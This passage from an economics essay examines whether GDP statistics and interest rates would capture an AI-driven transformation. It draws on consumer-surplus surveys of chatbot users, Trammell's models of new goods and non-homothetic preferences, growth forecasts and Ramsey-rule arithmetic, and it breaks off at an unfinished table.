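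Another test in the 2019 paper supports his doubts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people to pick the best and worst options from lists that mixed lost products with cuts in pay. People ranked losing all search engines for a year as worse than earning $500 less but better than earning $1,000 less. They ranked losing the entire internet as better than earning $5,000 less, and having no toilet at home as worse than earning $20,000 less. The two methods put products in much the same order, but their values for search engines differ by a factor of at least 17.

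Part of the gap comes from how the questions were framed. Accepting a pay cut to keep a product is close to paying for it, and income limits what people can pay but not what they can demand as compensation. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors prefer willingness to accept for products that people already have, and point out that people who are used to getting something free may refuse on principle to say what they would pay for it. That is a fair defence, but the $17,530 is still not money anyone would have spent on search engines.

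Some of this value may also be in GDP already. The researchers suggest that people value search engines and email so highly partly because they need them for work. If a freelance translator would demand $5,000 to go without email because she would lose $5,000 of business, that income is already part of GDP, and adding her answer to GDP would count it twice.

### Adding free products to GDP

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *GDP-B*, the published version of the 2023 paper, proposed a measure that adds the benefits of new and free goods to GDP. (The B stands for benefits.) The simpler of its two forms can be written as:

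total income = GDP in current dollars + (value per user × number of users)

The 2023 version calculates how much Facebook added to growth. The two summers' answers combined give a median value of $42.17 a month, or about $506 a year. Multiplied by 202 million American users, this is $102 billion, which raises total income in 2017 from $19.39 trillion to $19.49 trillion. Facebook did not exist in 2003, so nothing is added for that year. After inflation, total income including Facebook grew by 29.50% between 2003 and 2017, compared with 28.82% for official real GDP, so Facebook added about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth.

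The second form uses a reservation price for Facebook in 2003, which the researchers estimated at $2,152 a year by extending the demand curve. This raises Facebook's contribution to 0.11 points a year. Marginal Revolution's *Valuing free goods* quotes the resulting welfare gain as $231 billion over the whole period. But the researchers drew the curve without the answers to the lowest and highest offers, $1 and $1,000. Including them raises the reservation price to $8,126 and the welfare gain to just over $1 trillion.

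They also tested the method on part of a product, the smartphone camera. They asked 213 Dutch students how much money they would want to go without their smartphone cameras for a month, and sealed the cameras of some of those who accepted with tape that would break if peeled off. The median value was about €68 a month, with a margin of error from €34 to €137. That is close to the €70 one manufacturer was charging for replacement front and back cameras. The worked calculation in the 2023 paper puts the cameras' contribution to Dutch growth at 0.21 percentage points a year, but the abstract gives 0.63.

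Trammell sees GDP-B as a way to fill the gap that free products leave in GDP, but thinks it does not address the deeper reasons why a growth figure can fail to track welfare.

### What chatbots are worth to their users

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson applied the method to generative AI in a 2025 newspaper article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). They estimated that Americans gained about $97 billion in consumer surplus from these tools in 2024, while OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned roughly $7 billion from them in the United States. Slides by Collis show that the surplus was calculated by multiplying 82.3 million users by $98 a month and by 12 months.

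The blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025) calculated that $97 billion was 0.33% of American GDP but warned that the comparison might not be sensible. GDP measures production at market prices, so it leaves out the surplus people get from any product, including bread, plumbing and chatbots.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) later ran larger surveys for *What is Generative AI Worth?*, questioning about 1,500 American users in July 2025 and 1,900 in March 2026. They asked whether each person would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for a month in exchange for a sum between $1 and $500. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* has since added a survey from July 2026. The last column below compares the totals with GDP of $29.3 trillion in 2024 and about $30 trillion afterwards, the round figure Axios (2026) used in July.

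| Date | US users | Average value per user, per month | Total per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 82 million | $98 | $97 billion | 0.3% |
| July 2025 | 99 million | $98 | $116 billion | 0.4% |
| March 2026 | 115 million | $124.50 | $172 billion | 0.6% |
| July 2026 | more than in March | slightly less than in March | $183 billion | 0.6% |

The total surplus rose by $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026, so including it would have added about 0.2 percentage points to a year's growth. That is a lot for a product that many people use free, and several times the estimate for Facebook, but it is far too small to mean that official growth figures are missing an economic transformation. For true growth to be 30% while official growth was 3%, the surplus would have to rise by about $8 trillion in a year, 44 times the entire July 2026 estimate.

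Even the 0.2-point estimate depends on a small group of enthusiasts. In March 2026 the average value was $124.50 a month, but the median was only $11.48, so half of users would have given up every chatbot for about that much or less. About 12% refused even $500. The researchers capped values at $500, so these people account for $60 of the $124.50 average. The cap may make the estimate too low, since some of them might have wanted thousands. But the offers were hypothetical, and anyone who said no without thinking was also counted as an enthusiast. If 5% of users would have refused any offer in the survey but would really have given up AI for almost nothing, their answers would have added about $35 billion to the total.

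The Facebook calculation used the median to avoid this problem. Using the median for AI gives about $16 billion a year in March 2026, instead of $172 billion, and about $4 billion the previous July. That rise would add about 0.04 percentage points to growth. The average is the right figure for a total if the answers are accurate, because enthusiasts' gains are real, but it is much more sensitive to bad answers.

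Brynjolfsson and his co-authors acknowledge the problem with hypothetical questions, but argue that any bias is likely to be similar in each survey, which would make the change over time more reliable than the level. The total may be too low because it counts only users aged 18 to 64, and because people may forget about the AI built into search engines and other services. But almost half of the March sample used AI at work, so some of its value to them may already be in GDP through their pay. Some may also fear falling behind colleagues who keep using AI, a loss that would disappear if everyone gave it up together.

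The researchers asked about all AI tools at once because many can replace one another. The average user had tried 2.6 of them. Someone who uses ChatGPT and Gemini might give up either one for $1 but want $50 to give up both. Valuing them separately and adding the answers would give $2 instead of $50.

The same problem can make progress look like decline. Suppose a woman would want $100 a month to go without search engines. A new chatbot then does everything they do and is worth $10 a month more to her. She would now give up search engines for nothing and the chatbot for $10. The separate values add up to $10, down from $100, although she is $10 better off. The AI surveys largely avoid this problem because respondents consider giving up only AI, while keeping ordinary search. Anyone building a full GDP-B from separate surveys of hundreds of products would face it constantly.

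Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their $172 billion with worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion in 2025. The revenue figure is based on a July 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner and excludes sales to businesses. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, treated AI as a single sector and estimated its output at about $250 billion in 2025. Consumers may get far more value from chatbots than they pay for them, but the AI sector as a whole already contributes more to GDP than the gain to its American users estimated from surveys.

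### How AI enters the official figures

A household's $20 chatbot subscription counts towards GDP as consumer spending, but free use adds nothing. When a company pays for AI, the payment is usually an intermediate input, used up in making another product. If a publisher spends $1 million on AI translation and sells $10 million of books, GDP includes the $10 million without adding another $1 million for the translation. Lichtenberg (2025), in *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022*, reported that Goldman Sachs economists gave this as a reason why much of AI's contribution was hard to see in the official data.

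If AI lets the publisher produce the same books at lower cost and the publisher cuts its prices, statisticians will record the gain as lower prices and higher real output. If prices stay the same but the translations are better, statisticians will probably miss the gain. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) cites Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz, who argued in 2025 that national accounts may understate AI's contribution when AI improves quality or saves time.

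Statisticians also need a price index for AI itself, and by some measures its price is falling very fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent.

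Suppose people spend 1% of their money on AI in each of two years, and nothing else in the economy changes. If statisticians treat this year's subscription as the same product as last year's, they will record no growth. If they treat a given benchmark score as the product, people are getting 13 times as much AI for the same money. The economy has then grown by 12% when measured at last year's prices, but by only 0.9% at this year's much lower AI prices. American statisticians take the geometric mean of two such figures, which here gives 6.3%. If they updated the prices used as weights every quarter, they would get just under 3%. As Trammell notes, the choice of weights matters more when prices and quantities change a lot between measurements.

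The example is close to the actual numbers. Korinek and McKelvey's $250 billion is about 0.8% of American GDP, and they estimated that AI output was growing by roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. They attributed this growth to more data centres, more efficient chips and, above all, better algorithms. Statisticians using an index like theirs could report a boom that few households had noticed.

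The surveys suggest that a 13-fold adjustment would be much too large for ordinary users, because the average value of AI to each user rose by 27% between July 2025 and March 2026, then fell slightly. Epoch's figure could still be right, since people can get 13 times as much of something without being 13 times better off. When PhD-level science questions become cheaper to answer, a company that pays for millions of such answers may save a lot of money, but someone who asks a chatbot for recipes gains little. Statisticians would have to decide which tasks to price and how much weight to give each one.

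Government statisticians have little data on AI so far. Three economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), report in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that the detailed tables behind American GDP track three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but have no category solely for AI. They wrote that the bureau would probably need private data until government agencies collect AI prices, and that new government surveys would take many years. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) list measuring free and bundled AI, and tracking AI prices at constant quality, among the unsolved problems.

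Statistical agencies can take years to adjust prices for improvements in new products. Britain's Office for National Statistics began adjusting smartphone prices for individual features in 2011, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics started only in 2018, more than a decade after the first iPhone. Adjusting software prices is even harder, because companies may change the software every day.

Brookings has proposed separate lines in the national accounts for AI-related capital and services, along with measures of how households spend their time. In June 2026 the BEA's director promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year (Arora, 2026). They are meant to cover the production of AI, including data centres, algorithms and energy use, but not its value to people who use it for free.

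## Why even a perfect growth figure could miss a transformation

Better surveys and faster price updates would reduce the errors described so far, but claim B would hold even if statisticians made none, because daily life could change beyond recognition while correctly measured growth stayed ordinary. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the debate, found it somewhat implausible that competent statistical agencies would keep making large, predictable errors about AI, which is a good answer to claim A but doesn't address claim B.

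In Trammell's horse society, measured consumption can grow without limit as the number of horses grows, because a sensible consumption index doubles when the quantity of every good doubles. Measured modern consumption is finite however far statisticians mark down modern prices, so a large enough herd would exceed it, even if nobody would trade a modern life for that herd.

Output per person in the United States is nearly thirty times what it was in 1776. But as Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* points out, even George Washington, one of the richest Americans of his day, couldn't buy an air conditioner or comfortable dentures at any price.

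### When real GDP tracks welfare

Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming homothetic preferences, which means that rich and poor people spend the same share of their budgets on each good. More exactly, anyone who prefers one basket of goods to another must also prefer ten times the first basket to ten times the second.

Suppose everyone always spends half their money on food and half on books, and we represent their well-being by the square root of food × books. A 1% rise in food raises this number by about 0.5%. It raises real GDP by 0.5% too, because food has half of all spending. If the supply of food quadruples, both measures double, and if the supply of books then quadruples, both double again. The total is fourfold whichever comes first. (The number only ranks baskets, so a person whose number has doubled need not be twice as happy.)

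Trammell shows that this holds for any homothetic preferences, provided everyone shares them and they don't change. Shoppers divide their spending so that another dollar would bring the same benefit on any good. A good's share of spending therefore reflects how much people value having 1% more of it.

Real preferences are not homothetic, meaning that people divide their spending differently as they get richer. A starving person spends a far larger share of their money on basic food than Elon Musk does. Suppose food and books both become four times as plentiful, but people can eat only so much. The extra food steadily lowers food's share of spending from 50% to 20%, while the extra books leave the shares unchanged. The extra food multiplies real GDP by about 1.6 whether it arrives before or after the books. The extra books multiply it by about 3 if they arrive after the food, when books take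 80% of spending, but by only 2 if they arrive before it. Real GDP therefore grows almost fivefold if food comes first and 3.2-fold if books come first, even though people start and end with the same goods in both cases.

Measured growth between two dates can depend on the order of events between them, which economists call path dependence. In an October 2025 interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagined an America identical to the real one in 1950 and again in 2025, but with the iPhone arriving in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006. He said that unless preferences are homothetic, identical and unchanging, some reordering of events could make perfectly measured growth between the two dates equal any number. He concluded that real GDP is not a quantity. His interviewer, Anson Ho, objected that physicists call work a quantity although it depends on the path an object takes. That is a fair objection,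 but people use real GDP to find out how well off a country has become, whereas nobody uses the work done on an object to find out where it is now.

Using the same prices for every year would make the order of events irrelevant, but it creates a worse problem, because the results depend heavily on which year's prices are used. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis once valued output at the prices of a single base year. In a 1995 article, quoted by a reader of John Wentworth's essay *What do GDP growth curves really mean*, the bureau explained that its estimates had become highly sensitive to the choice of year, especially after computer prices collapsed. It switched to chain-weighting, which in effect makes every year a base year. The physicist Jess Riedel gave transistors as an example of the problem with fixed prices. A transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949, and factories now make nearly a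 sextillion a year (a one followed by 21 zeros). At 1949 prices, transistors alone would put annual output at about a trillion trillion dollars.

### Food and string quartets

Trammell and Jones use an economy with two goods to show how far real GDP and welfare can diverge. Everyone produces either food or string quartet performances. Output per worker grows by 5% a year for food and 1% for quartets. Each good can add only so much to well-being, because even an unlimited supply of apples brings limited pleasure in a day. Before anyone invents the quartet, people spend all their money on food, and real GDP grows by 5% a year.

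One simple case of their formula sets the well-being from c units of a good at c/(1 + c), which never quite reaches 1. Suppose that at first the economy can make 10 units of food, and performances cost so much that people are only just willing to buy one. Working the example forward gives these figures:

| Years since the invention | Quartets' share of spending | Real GDP growth | Well-being with quartets | Well-being without quartets |
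|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.0% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 73% | 2.1% | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 93% | 1.3% | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| 200 | over 99% | 1.0% | 1.37 | 1.00 |

Food becomes so plentiful that another unit is worth very little, and its price relative to a quartet performance collapses. People move their spending to quartets. Growth is the average of 5% for food and 1% for quartets, weighted by spending, so it falls towards 1%. After a century, real GDP is about 11 times its original level. Without quartets it would be more than 130 times that level, although everyone would be worse off.

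The statistics in this example contain no hidden error. Performances go on sale at their reservation price, so the index misses no fall in price when they arrive. The gap comes entirely from the ceilings, which make preferences non-homothetic. With the same formula, one unit of food is better than a tenth of a unit each of food and music (0.50 against 0.18), but when both baskets are 100 times larger, the mixed one is better (1.82 against 0.99).

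If quartets later disappeared, the economy would again have only food, but its real GDP would be lower than if it had never had quartets. A government could therefore raise growth by banning quartets from the start.

Trammell had published a version with AI in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025). The economy begins with one good and grows by 2% a year. A technological advance then automates all production and makes a second good possible. Each time the quantity of the first good doubles, the value of an extra unit halves, while an extra unit of the second good is always worth the same. For 14 years, productivity in making both goods rises by 30% a year. People put all the extra capacity into the second good, and real GDP grows by 30% a year. By the end, they have 66 units of the second good for each unit of the first.

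At that point the second good stops improving, and productivity in the first starts growing by 100% a year. Because only 1/67 of spending goes to the first good, real GDP grows by about 1.5% a year, more slowly than before automation. If the second good had never existed, real GDP would have grown by 100% a year.

### When every good becomes free

Growth slows in these examples because one of the goods improves slowly or not at all. In his August 2026 essay, Trammell describes an economy in which every good eventually becomes free, yet real GDP never grows any faster. He compares it to publishing, where anyone can now open as many copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like for free. If people read only old stories, the output of books would already have exploded. But readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

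In the model, an endless line of goods becomes free one after another. Until a good becomes free, its price is proportional to the time left. The benefit from x units of any good is 1 − e^(−x), so the benefit from each good again has a ceiling of 1. With the budget Trammell chose, people buy only goods that are less than one period from being free.

When a good has i periods left before it becomes free, people buy −ln(i) units of it, and that quantity grows at a rate of 1/(−i ln i). The good's weight in total spending is −4i ln i. Its contribution to GDP growth is its growth rate multiplied by its weight, which is 4 whatever the value of i. For example, the quantity bought grows about 7.5 times as fast for a good one-hundredth of a period from being free as for one half a period away, but people spend about 7.5 times less on it. Adding up all the goods that people pay for gives growth of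 400% per period, for ever. A period can be any length, so if one lasted a century, real GDP would grow at a constant rate of about 4% a year.

Meanwhile, free goods pile up and people keep getting better off. Production of each good explodes just as it stops affecting the growth figure.

Trammell tentatively guesses that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since family sizes fell. He cites the economist James Bessen, who documented that important categories of goods take a rising share of spending at first and a falling share later. Early on, a lower price brings in so many buyers that total spending on the good rises. Later, when people have nearly all they want, a lower price means they spend less.

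New goods can also slow measured growth by dividing researchers' attention. Suppose a fixed number of researchers could raise productivity by 5% a year if they all worked on one good. If they divide their time equally among five goods, and discoveries about one don't help with the others, productivity in each rises by only 1% a year. Real GDP then grows by 1% instead of 5%, even if people would much rather have all five goods. Many growth models use this mechanism to explain why growth has not accelerated despite a large increase in the number of researchers. Trammell adds that if producers improve mainly through practice, new goods may improve slowly at first because producers make so few of them.

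People in richer countries do still tend to live better. If two countries have access to the same goods, the one with the higher GDP has more of them. Real GDP is also a good guide to booms and recessions, when the range of goods hardly changes. But Trammell argues that it is a poor guide to which of two possible futures, say in 2046, would be better, and that we should often hope for the one with slower growth.

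### Can more of the old goods replace the new?

Most growth models rule out the horse problem by treating goods as substitutes. Since Paul Romer's 1990 paper on growth, economists have usually combined all goods into a single measure of consumption, with an elasticity of substitution, σ, above 1. Suppose σ is 2 and every good costs $1. Someone who divides their spending evenly then has consumption equal to their spending multiplied by the number of goods. Losing half the goods is as bad as losing half their income, and doubling their income would make up for the lost goods.

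In the model from Trammell's talk, the goods are complements, with σ below 1, and money can't always make up for losing some of them. Suppose x units of a good bring a benefit of 1 − 1/x. Someone with $400 and a choice of 100 goods at $1 a unit buys four of each, for a total benefit of 75. With only 50 goods on sale, the total stays below 50 however much they spend.

Whether goods are assumed to be substitutes or complements also determines which goods dominate the growth figure. If they are substitutes, people shift their spending towards whatever is getting cheaper, so the fastest-growing goods gain weight and growth rises. If they are complements, spending shifts towards the slowest-growing goods, which lowers growth.

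Trammell accepts that the real economy contains both kinds of new good. His argument requires only that some important new goods complement old ones. The price studies can't settle whether they do, because they mostly estimated σ for close substitutes such as brands of juice. Few people would say that enough bread could replace antibiotics, but it is much harder to say whether the new goods AI produces will mostly be complements, like antibiotics, or close substitutes for existing goods, like another brand of juice.

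### Whether this is ordinary cost disease

In a comment on Trammell's 2025 post, Riedel argued that the result was "basically Baumol". The economist William Baumol showed that sectors with slow productivity growth tend to absorb more and more spending, a pattern known as cost disease. The string quartet is the standard example, because four musicians take as long to play a piece today as they did two centuries ago.

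Riedel changed the 2025 model so that the second good had always been available. People ignore it until they have enough of the first, then start buying it, and growth falls towards the second good's slower rate even though nothing has been invented or automated. Riedel therefore attributes the slowdown to people's preferences, and he considers past experience a reasonable guide to how they will spend. If some people want to explore the galaxy, he added, they will keep spending on things that have no natural limit, and real GDP should grow rapidly.

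Trammell agreed that the mechanism was the same, but thought people had overlooked an important case. Economists who cite cost disease as a limit on AI usually have in mind goods that only humans can make, such as handicrafts, and skeptics reply that few such goods exist. Trammell's example doesn't depend on such goods, because machines make everything and growth still slows when they also make something new. He also thought the timing would be less of a coincidence than Riedel supposed, because if full automation makes the new goods possible, the shift in spending should arrive with it.

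Another commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, thought the slowdown would depend on whether the new products needed much human labour. If machines could make them without it, he expected productivity in making them to keep rising, which would prevent the slowdown. Trammell replied that growth could slow even without slow improvement in productivity, as in the model with successive free goods. But he also told Riedel that he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the boost from automation, and said they might add to growth if their production improved faster than average.

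### A money measure of the gains

Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, offers some support to both sides. He set out to explain why American GDP per person has grown at a nearly constant rate since about 1830, when no single product improves at a constant rate for that long. In his model, the number of new goods arriving each year is constant. Production of each good improves quickly at first and then more slowly, while people gradually move their spending to newer goods. Measured growth settles at:

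g = β(ψ − ε)/(1 − ε)

β is how fast productivity improves for the newest goods, ψ is how much past improvements help producers make further ones, and ε is the elasticity of substitution, which in the basic model is below 1. In one of his numerical examples, β is 4%, ψ is 0.9 and ε is 0.8, which gives growth of 2% a year.

The formula for measured growth does not include the number of new goods. In Horii's analysis, if researchers became 10% more productive, they would permanently produce 10% more new goods each year, but measured growth would rise only temporarily before returning to its old rate. If AI sped up invention in this way, real GDP growth would show a temporary boom.

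Horii compares measured growth with a money measure of welfare. He asks how much money people would need, at the old prices and without the new goods, to be as well off as they are later. Over a short period, this amount grows in proportion to real GDP but somewhat faster, because official statistics leave out the surplus from new goods. This omission is a claim A error.

Over longer periods the two measures diverge. The money measure grows faster and faster and becomes infinite after a finite time, because by then no sum would make up for losing the new goods. With the values in Horii's example, this happens in less than 200 years. His model therefore supports using real GDP to compare neighbouring years but, like Trammell's horse example, not to compare distant centuries.

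### Forecasts of growth after full automation

Trammell still thinks AI could make measured growth explode. If robots can do every job, including building more robots, the economy can grow by copying them. Suppose each robot can build A robots a year and people invest a share s of output in new ones. The number of robots and real GDP then both grow at a rate of s × A. Trammell uses octopuses as a lower limit on how large A could become, because they can multiply as much as 250,000-fold in a year given enough resources. He also argues that if machines did everything people do, but 100 times faster, a thousand years of invention might take ten.

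The first argument assumes homothetic preferences, and the simplest form of the second assumes that machines would invent the same things in the same order as people. Trammell finds both arguments powerful but not conclusive. An economy that grows 30% a year for 25 years ends up about 700 times its original size. He considers that a larger gap than the one between bare subsistence and a middle-class life today, and says he has no idea how people that rich would choose between more of the same goods and greater variety.

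His forecasts are correspondingly wide. If machines automate everything, he treats growth one million to ten million times faster than today's as a natural central case. The middle half of his estimates for the peak rate runs from ten to a trillion times today's rate. He therefore gives a one-in-four chance of a peak below ten times today's rate, including the possibility that growth will be slower than it is now.

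He also sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources, beaches, historical artefacts or the human touch, will permanently hold growth down before it has risen tenfold. Combining the two chances gives 1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3), or one-half, so Trammell gives even odds that growth will peak at no more than ten times today's rate. In the October 2025 interview with Epoch AI, he had called a tenfold rise within 50 years more likely than not. These numbers are his own judgement, and he describes himself as better at generating insights than at weighing them.

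Other economists expect much less growth in the near term. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline, although they expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing very rapidly. They make no forecast for 2080 or 2100. Trammell could agree with them about the near term, because he finds it plausible that regulation and slow adoption will hold growth back for two or three decades.

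Chow and colleagues call AI transformative when growth reaches 30%, which is ten times today's rate if world growth is now about 3%. On Trammell's odds, growth may well stay below that threshold even if machines learn to do every job. Investors who expected new goods to hold growth down could then be right to expect ordinary GDP growth while also expecting daily life to change completely. Trammell would track that change with other measures, such as energy use and what people will pay to reduce their risk of death.

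## Whether new goods would keep interest rates low

If GDP growth stayed ordinary during a transformation, interest rates could stay ordinary too. In Trammell's economy where one good after another becomes free, households spend the same number of dollars every year, and the last dollar always brings the same enjoyment. If real GDP grows by 4% a year, the price index falls by 4% a year, so an inflation-linked bond pays about 4% fewer dollars for each year a saver waits. Savers with a time preference of 1% would therefore want a real return of about 5%, even if they foresaw every new product.

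Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument is about growth of 30% a year. For interest rates to stay low with growth that fast, new goods would have to keep a dollar valuable to people whose spending doubles about every two and a half years.

### A Ramsey rule with new goods

In his talk, Trammell assumes that every good brings its own benefit and that each further unit brings less. If all goods cost the same, a household will divide its spending equally among them. Suppose it spends $100 a day on ten goods, or $10 on each. If its spending doubles and the range of goods stays the same, it spends $20 on each, and with θ at 2, its last dollar is worth a quarter as much as before. If the range doubles too, it spends $10 on each of twenty goods, and its last dollar is worth the same as before.

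Marginal utility therefore depends on spending per product, which grows at the rate of total spending, g, minus the growth of the product range, n. The Ramsey rule becomes:

r = ρ + θ(g − n)

Here g is the growth of spending measured in existing goods, which is the growth of dollar spending minus inflation in the prices of goods already on sale. Official growth figures come fairly close to this, because statisticians usually leave out the benefit of new products. A perfect index would include that benefit in g, and the formula would have to change. A good counts toward the product range only if more of the existing goods could not replace it, so another brand of juice adds nothing to n.

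We can illustrate the rule by setting ρ at 1% and θ at 2, and supposing that past growth and the past real interest rate were both 2%. The ordinary Ramsey rule predicts a rate of 5%, which is three percentage points too high. If new goods explain the whole difference, the product range grew by 1.5% a year and accounted for three-quarters of growth. The table shows what the rule predicts with these values if growth rises to 30%.

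| Growth of the product range (n) | Share of growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 61% |
| 22.5% | 75%, as in the past | 16% |
| 27% | 90% | 7% |
| 29.5% | 98% | 2% |

New goods could greatly reduce the rise in real interest rates. But if they kept only their past share of growth, the real rate would still reach 16%, several times any rate in the historical data Chow and colleagues assembled. To keep it at 2%, new goods would have to account for almost all growth. That would mean the number of goods that cannot replace one another rising more than 2,000-fold within 30 years, compared with about 1.6-fold at the past rate. New goods would therefore stop interest rates from signalling expected growth only if AI shifted growth towards them far more than earlier technologies did.

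The 16% figure does not depend on the choice of θ. If θ were 5, the same past growth and interest rates would imply that new goods made up 90% of growth instead of 75%. At 30% growth, the rule would then give 1% plus five times 3%, or 16% again. A higher θ makes each extra dollar per product lose value faster, but it also implies that new goods held rates down more in the past.

Time preference matters much more. If ρ were zero, growth would have to explain the entire past rate of 2%, and the same calculation would give a predicted rate of 30%. If ρ were 1.8%, growth would explain only 0.2 points of the past rate, and the predicted rate would be 4.8%. One could therefore defend the objection by arguing that interest rates have always reflected impatience far more than growth, but this conflicts with evidence that faster-growing countries have tended to have higher real rates.

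Nobody has measured n well enough to treat these numbers as forecasts. The estimate from price studies most comparable to n is that additional products contributed 0.1 to 0.3 points of annual growth, far below 1.5 points. However, that estimate comes from a model that treats an antibiotic as no more distinctive than a new soap.

Trammell suggests estimating n by comparing how people invest with how they save. People often accept much lower average returns to avoid risk, as though θ were high, but they save for a richer future as though θ were low. In our example, an economist who ignored new goods would divide the 1 percentage point of interest due to growth by the 2% growth rate and conclude from saving behaviour that θ was 0.5. Growth of 1.5% in the product range would account for the gap if choices about risk showed that θ was really 2.

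This method attributes the whole gap to new goods, which may explain only part of it. People also save because they fear losing their jobs or falling ill. If such fears had lowered past rates by the full three points, and kept lowering them by the same amount, growth of 30% would raise the real rate to 58%.

### When better quality makes a dollar worth more

Decker argued that people would save more if goods improved while their prices stayed the same. Whether he is right depends on what the improvement does.

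If better quality works like a larger quantity, as with the double-sized loaf, it has opposite effects on the value of a dollar. Suppose the number of units people buy grows at a rate m and their quality improves at a rate k. Each dollar buys k more of what people want, which encourages saving. But people are also better supplied, by m + k, which lowers the value of anything extra. The interest rate, measured in units of the product, is:

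r = ρ + θ(m + k) − k

This equals ρ + θm + (θ − 1)k. Better quality lowers the interest rate only when θ is below 1. When θ is above 1, better quality makes people want to save less.

Economists disagree about whether θ is above or below 1. Halperin said in the Future of Life Institute interview that macroeconomists tend to think it is above 1, while financial economists tend to think it is below. His estimates with Chow and Mazlish suggest that it is above 1, in which case this kind of improvement would have the opposite effect on interest rates to the one Decker argues for.

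New products that substitute for old ones have the same effect as better quality. In the usual growth model with σ at 2, doubling the range of goods is as good as doubling everyone's spending. If θ is above 1, the larger range then raises the interest rate, the opposite of the result in Trammell's model. Scanlon (2019), in *New goods and asset prices*, similarly distinguishes new groups of products from new brands or better quality within a group. In his model, new groups raise the value of future spending and lower the risk-free interest rate. Unpredictable changes in brands and quality make the value of spending more volatile, which raises the extra return investors demand for holding shares.

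When θ is above 1, Decker is right only if the new quality gives people something that more of the old good cannot. Television may be a good example, since no number of black-and-white sets will show a football match in colour. Suppose better concerts double the enjoyment of every hour of music, including the last hour someone buys. A dollar spent on music then brings twice the enjoyment, whatever θ is.

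An improvement of this kind enters the formula in the same way as a wider range of goods, and it has to be just as large. If θ is 2 and there were no new goods, it must have raised the enjoyment from any given quantity by 3% a year to explain past interest rates. If spending grew by 30% a year, it would have to raise that enjoyment by 59% a year to keep the real rate at 2%.

Decker's conclusion that interest rates could fall requires AI to improve goods so much that people would value the last dollar they spend more than they do today, even though they would be spending far more. This could happen, but product improvements alone don't show that it will.

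### Growth that never reaches the price index

Inflation-linked bonds are tied to a published price index rather than to true inflation. If the index overstates inflation, the bonds pay investors more than they need to keep up with true inflation, and this extra payment changes the yield they will accept.

Let b be the number of percentage points by which the index overstates annual inflation. If official figures show growth of m, true growth is m + b, and by the ordinary Ramsey rule savers want a true real return of ρ + θ(m + b). An inflation-linked bond with a yield of y gives them a true return of y + b, because its payments rise b points too fast. They will therefore accept a yield of:

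y = ρ + θm + (θ − 1)b

This is the quality formula, with the bias in place of unrecorded improvement. When θ is 1, the last term disappears, so hidden growth does not affect the yield. A future dollar is worth less to people because they are richer, but the bond pays just enough extra to offset this.

The table shows this calculation with ρ at 1%. In the first two rows, official growth is 3%, with no bias in the first row and a bias of one percentage point in the second. In the last two rows, true growth is 30%.

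| Official growth | Hidden growth | Yield if θ = 0.5 | Yield if θ = 1 | Yield if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | none | 2.5% | 4% | 7% |
| 3% | 1 point | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 22.5% | 7.5 points | 8.5% | 23.5% | 53.5% |
| 3% | 27 points | −11% | 4% | 34% |

The last row is a problem for anyone who relies on inflation-linked bonds, because Chow and colleagues use a θ of 1 in their benchmark calculation. If statisticians missed 27 points of growth, the market could expect 30% growth and the yield would still be 4%. In this case, claim A, that the statistics miss gains, would help explain why rates are low.

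Errors in the index would have to be extraordinarily large to remove the signal, though, rather than just weaken it. In the third row, statisticians miss a quarter of growth, close to what Aghion and colleagues estimated for recent decades from market shares. Yields still reach 23.5% when θ is 1 and 8.5% when θ is 0.5.

A bond that pays a fixed number of dollars has the same problem. Its yield compensates savers for true inflation, whatever the official figure is. But anyone who subtracted expected official inflation from that yield to get a real rate would subtract b points too many, which gives the same formula.

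### When investors are unsure

In the analysis so far, investors are certain that a transformation is coming. A real bond market combines the views of people who expect one, people who don't and people who have never thought about it.

Suppose investors would normally lend for 30 years at a real rate of 2%. They would pay about $55 today for a bond that returned $100 of today's purchasing power. Now suppose they believe there is a 20% chance that, within those 30 years, AI will make everyone so rich that $100 is worth almost nothing to them. The bond is useful only in the other 80% of cases, so they will pay about $44. At that price the bond yields about 2.75%, which is only three-quarters of a percentage point higher than before.

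Bond buyers care about what a payment will be worth to them in each possible future, so the calculation has to weight each future by marginal utility, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explained in their January 2023 post. The futures with the most growth therefore have the least influence on the price. Putting average growth into the ordinary Ramsey rule omits this weighting and gives a very different answer. A 20% chance of 30% growth and an 80% chance of 1% growth average 6.8%, which implies a rate of 7.8% when ρ is 1% and θ is 1.

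New goods weaken this signal further by making a dollar more useful in the transformed future. The table shows how the change in a 30-year yield would depend on how likely investors think a transformation is and how much a dollar would be worth to them afterwards, relative to an ordinary future.

| Value of a dollar after a transformation | 20% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
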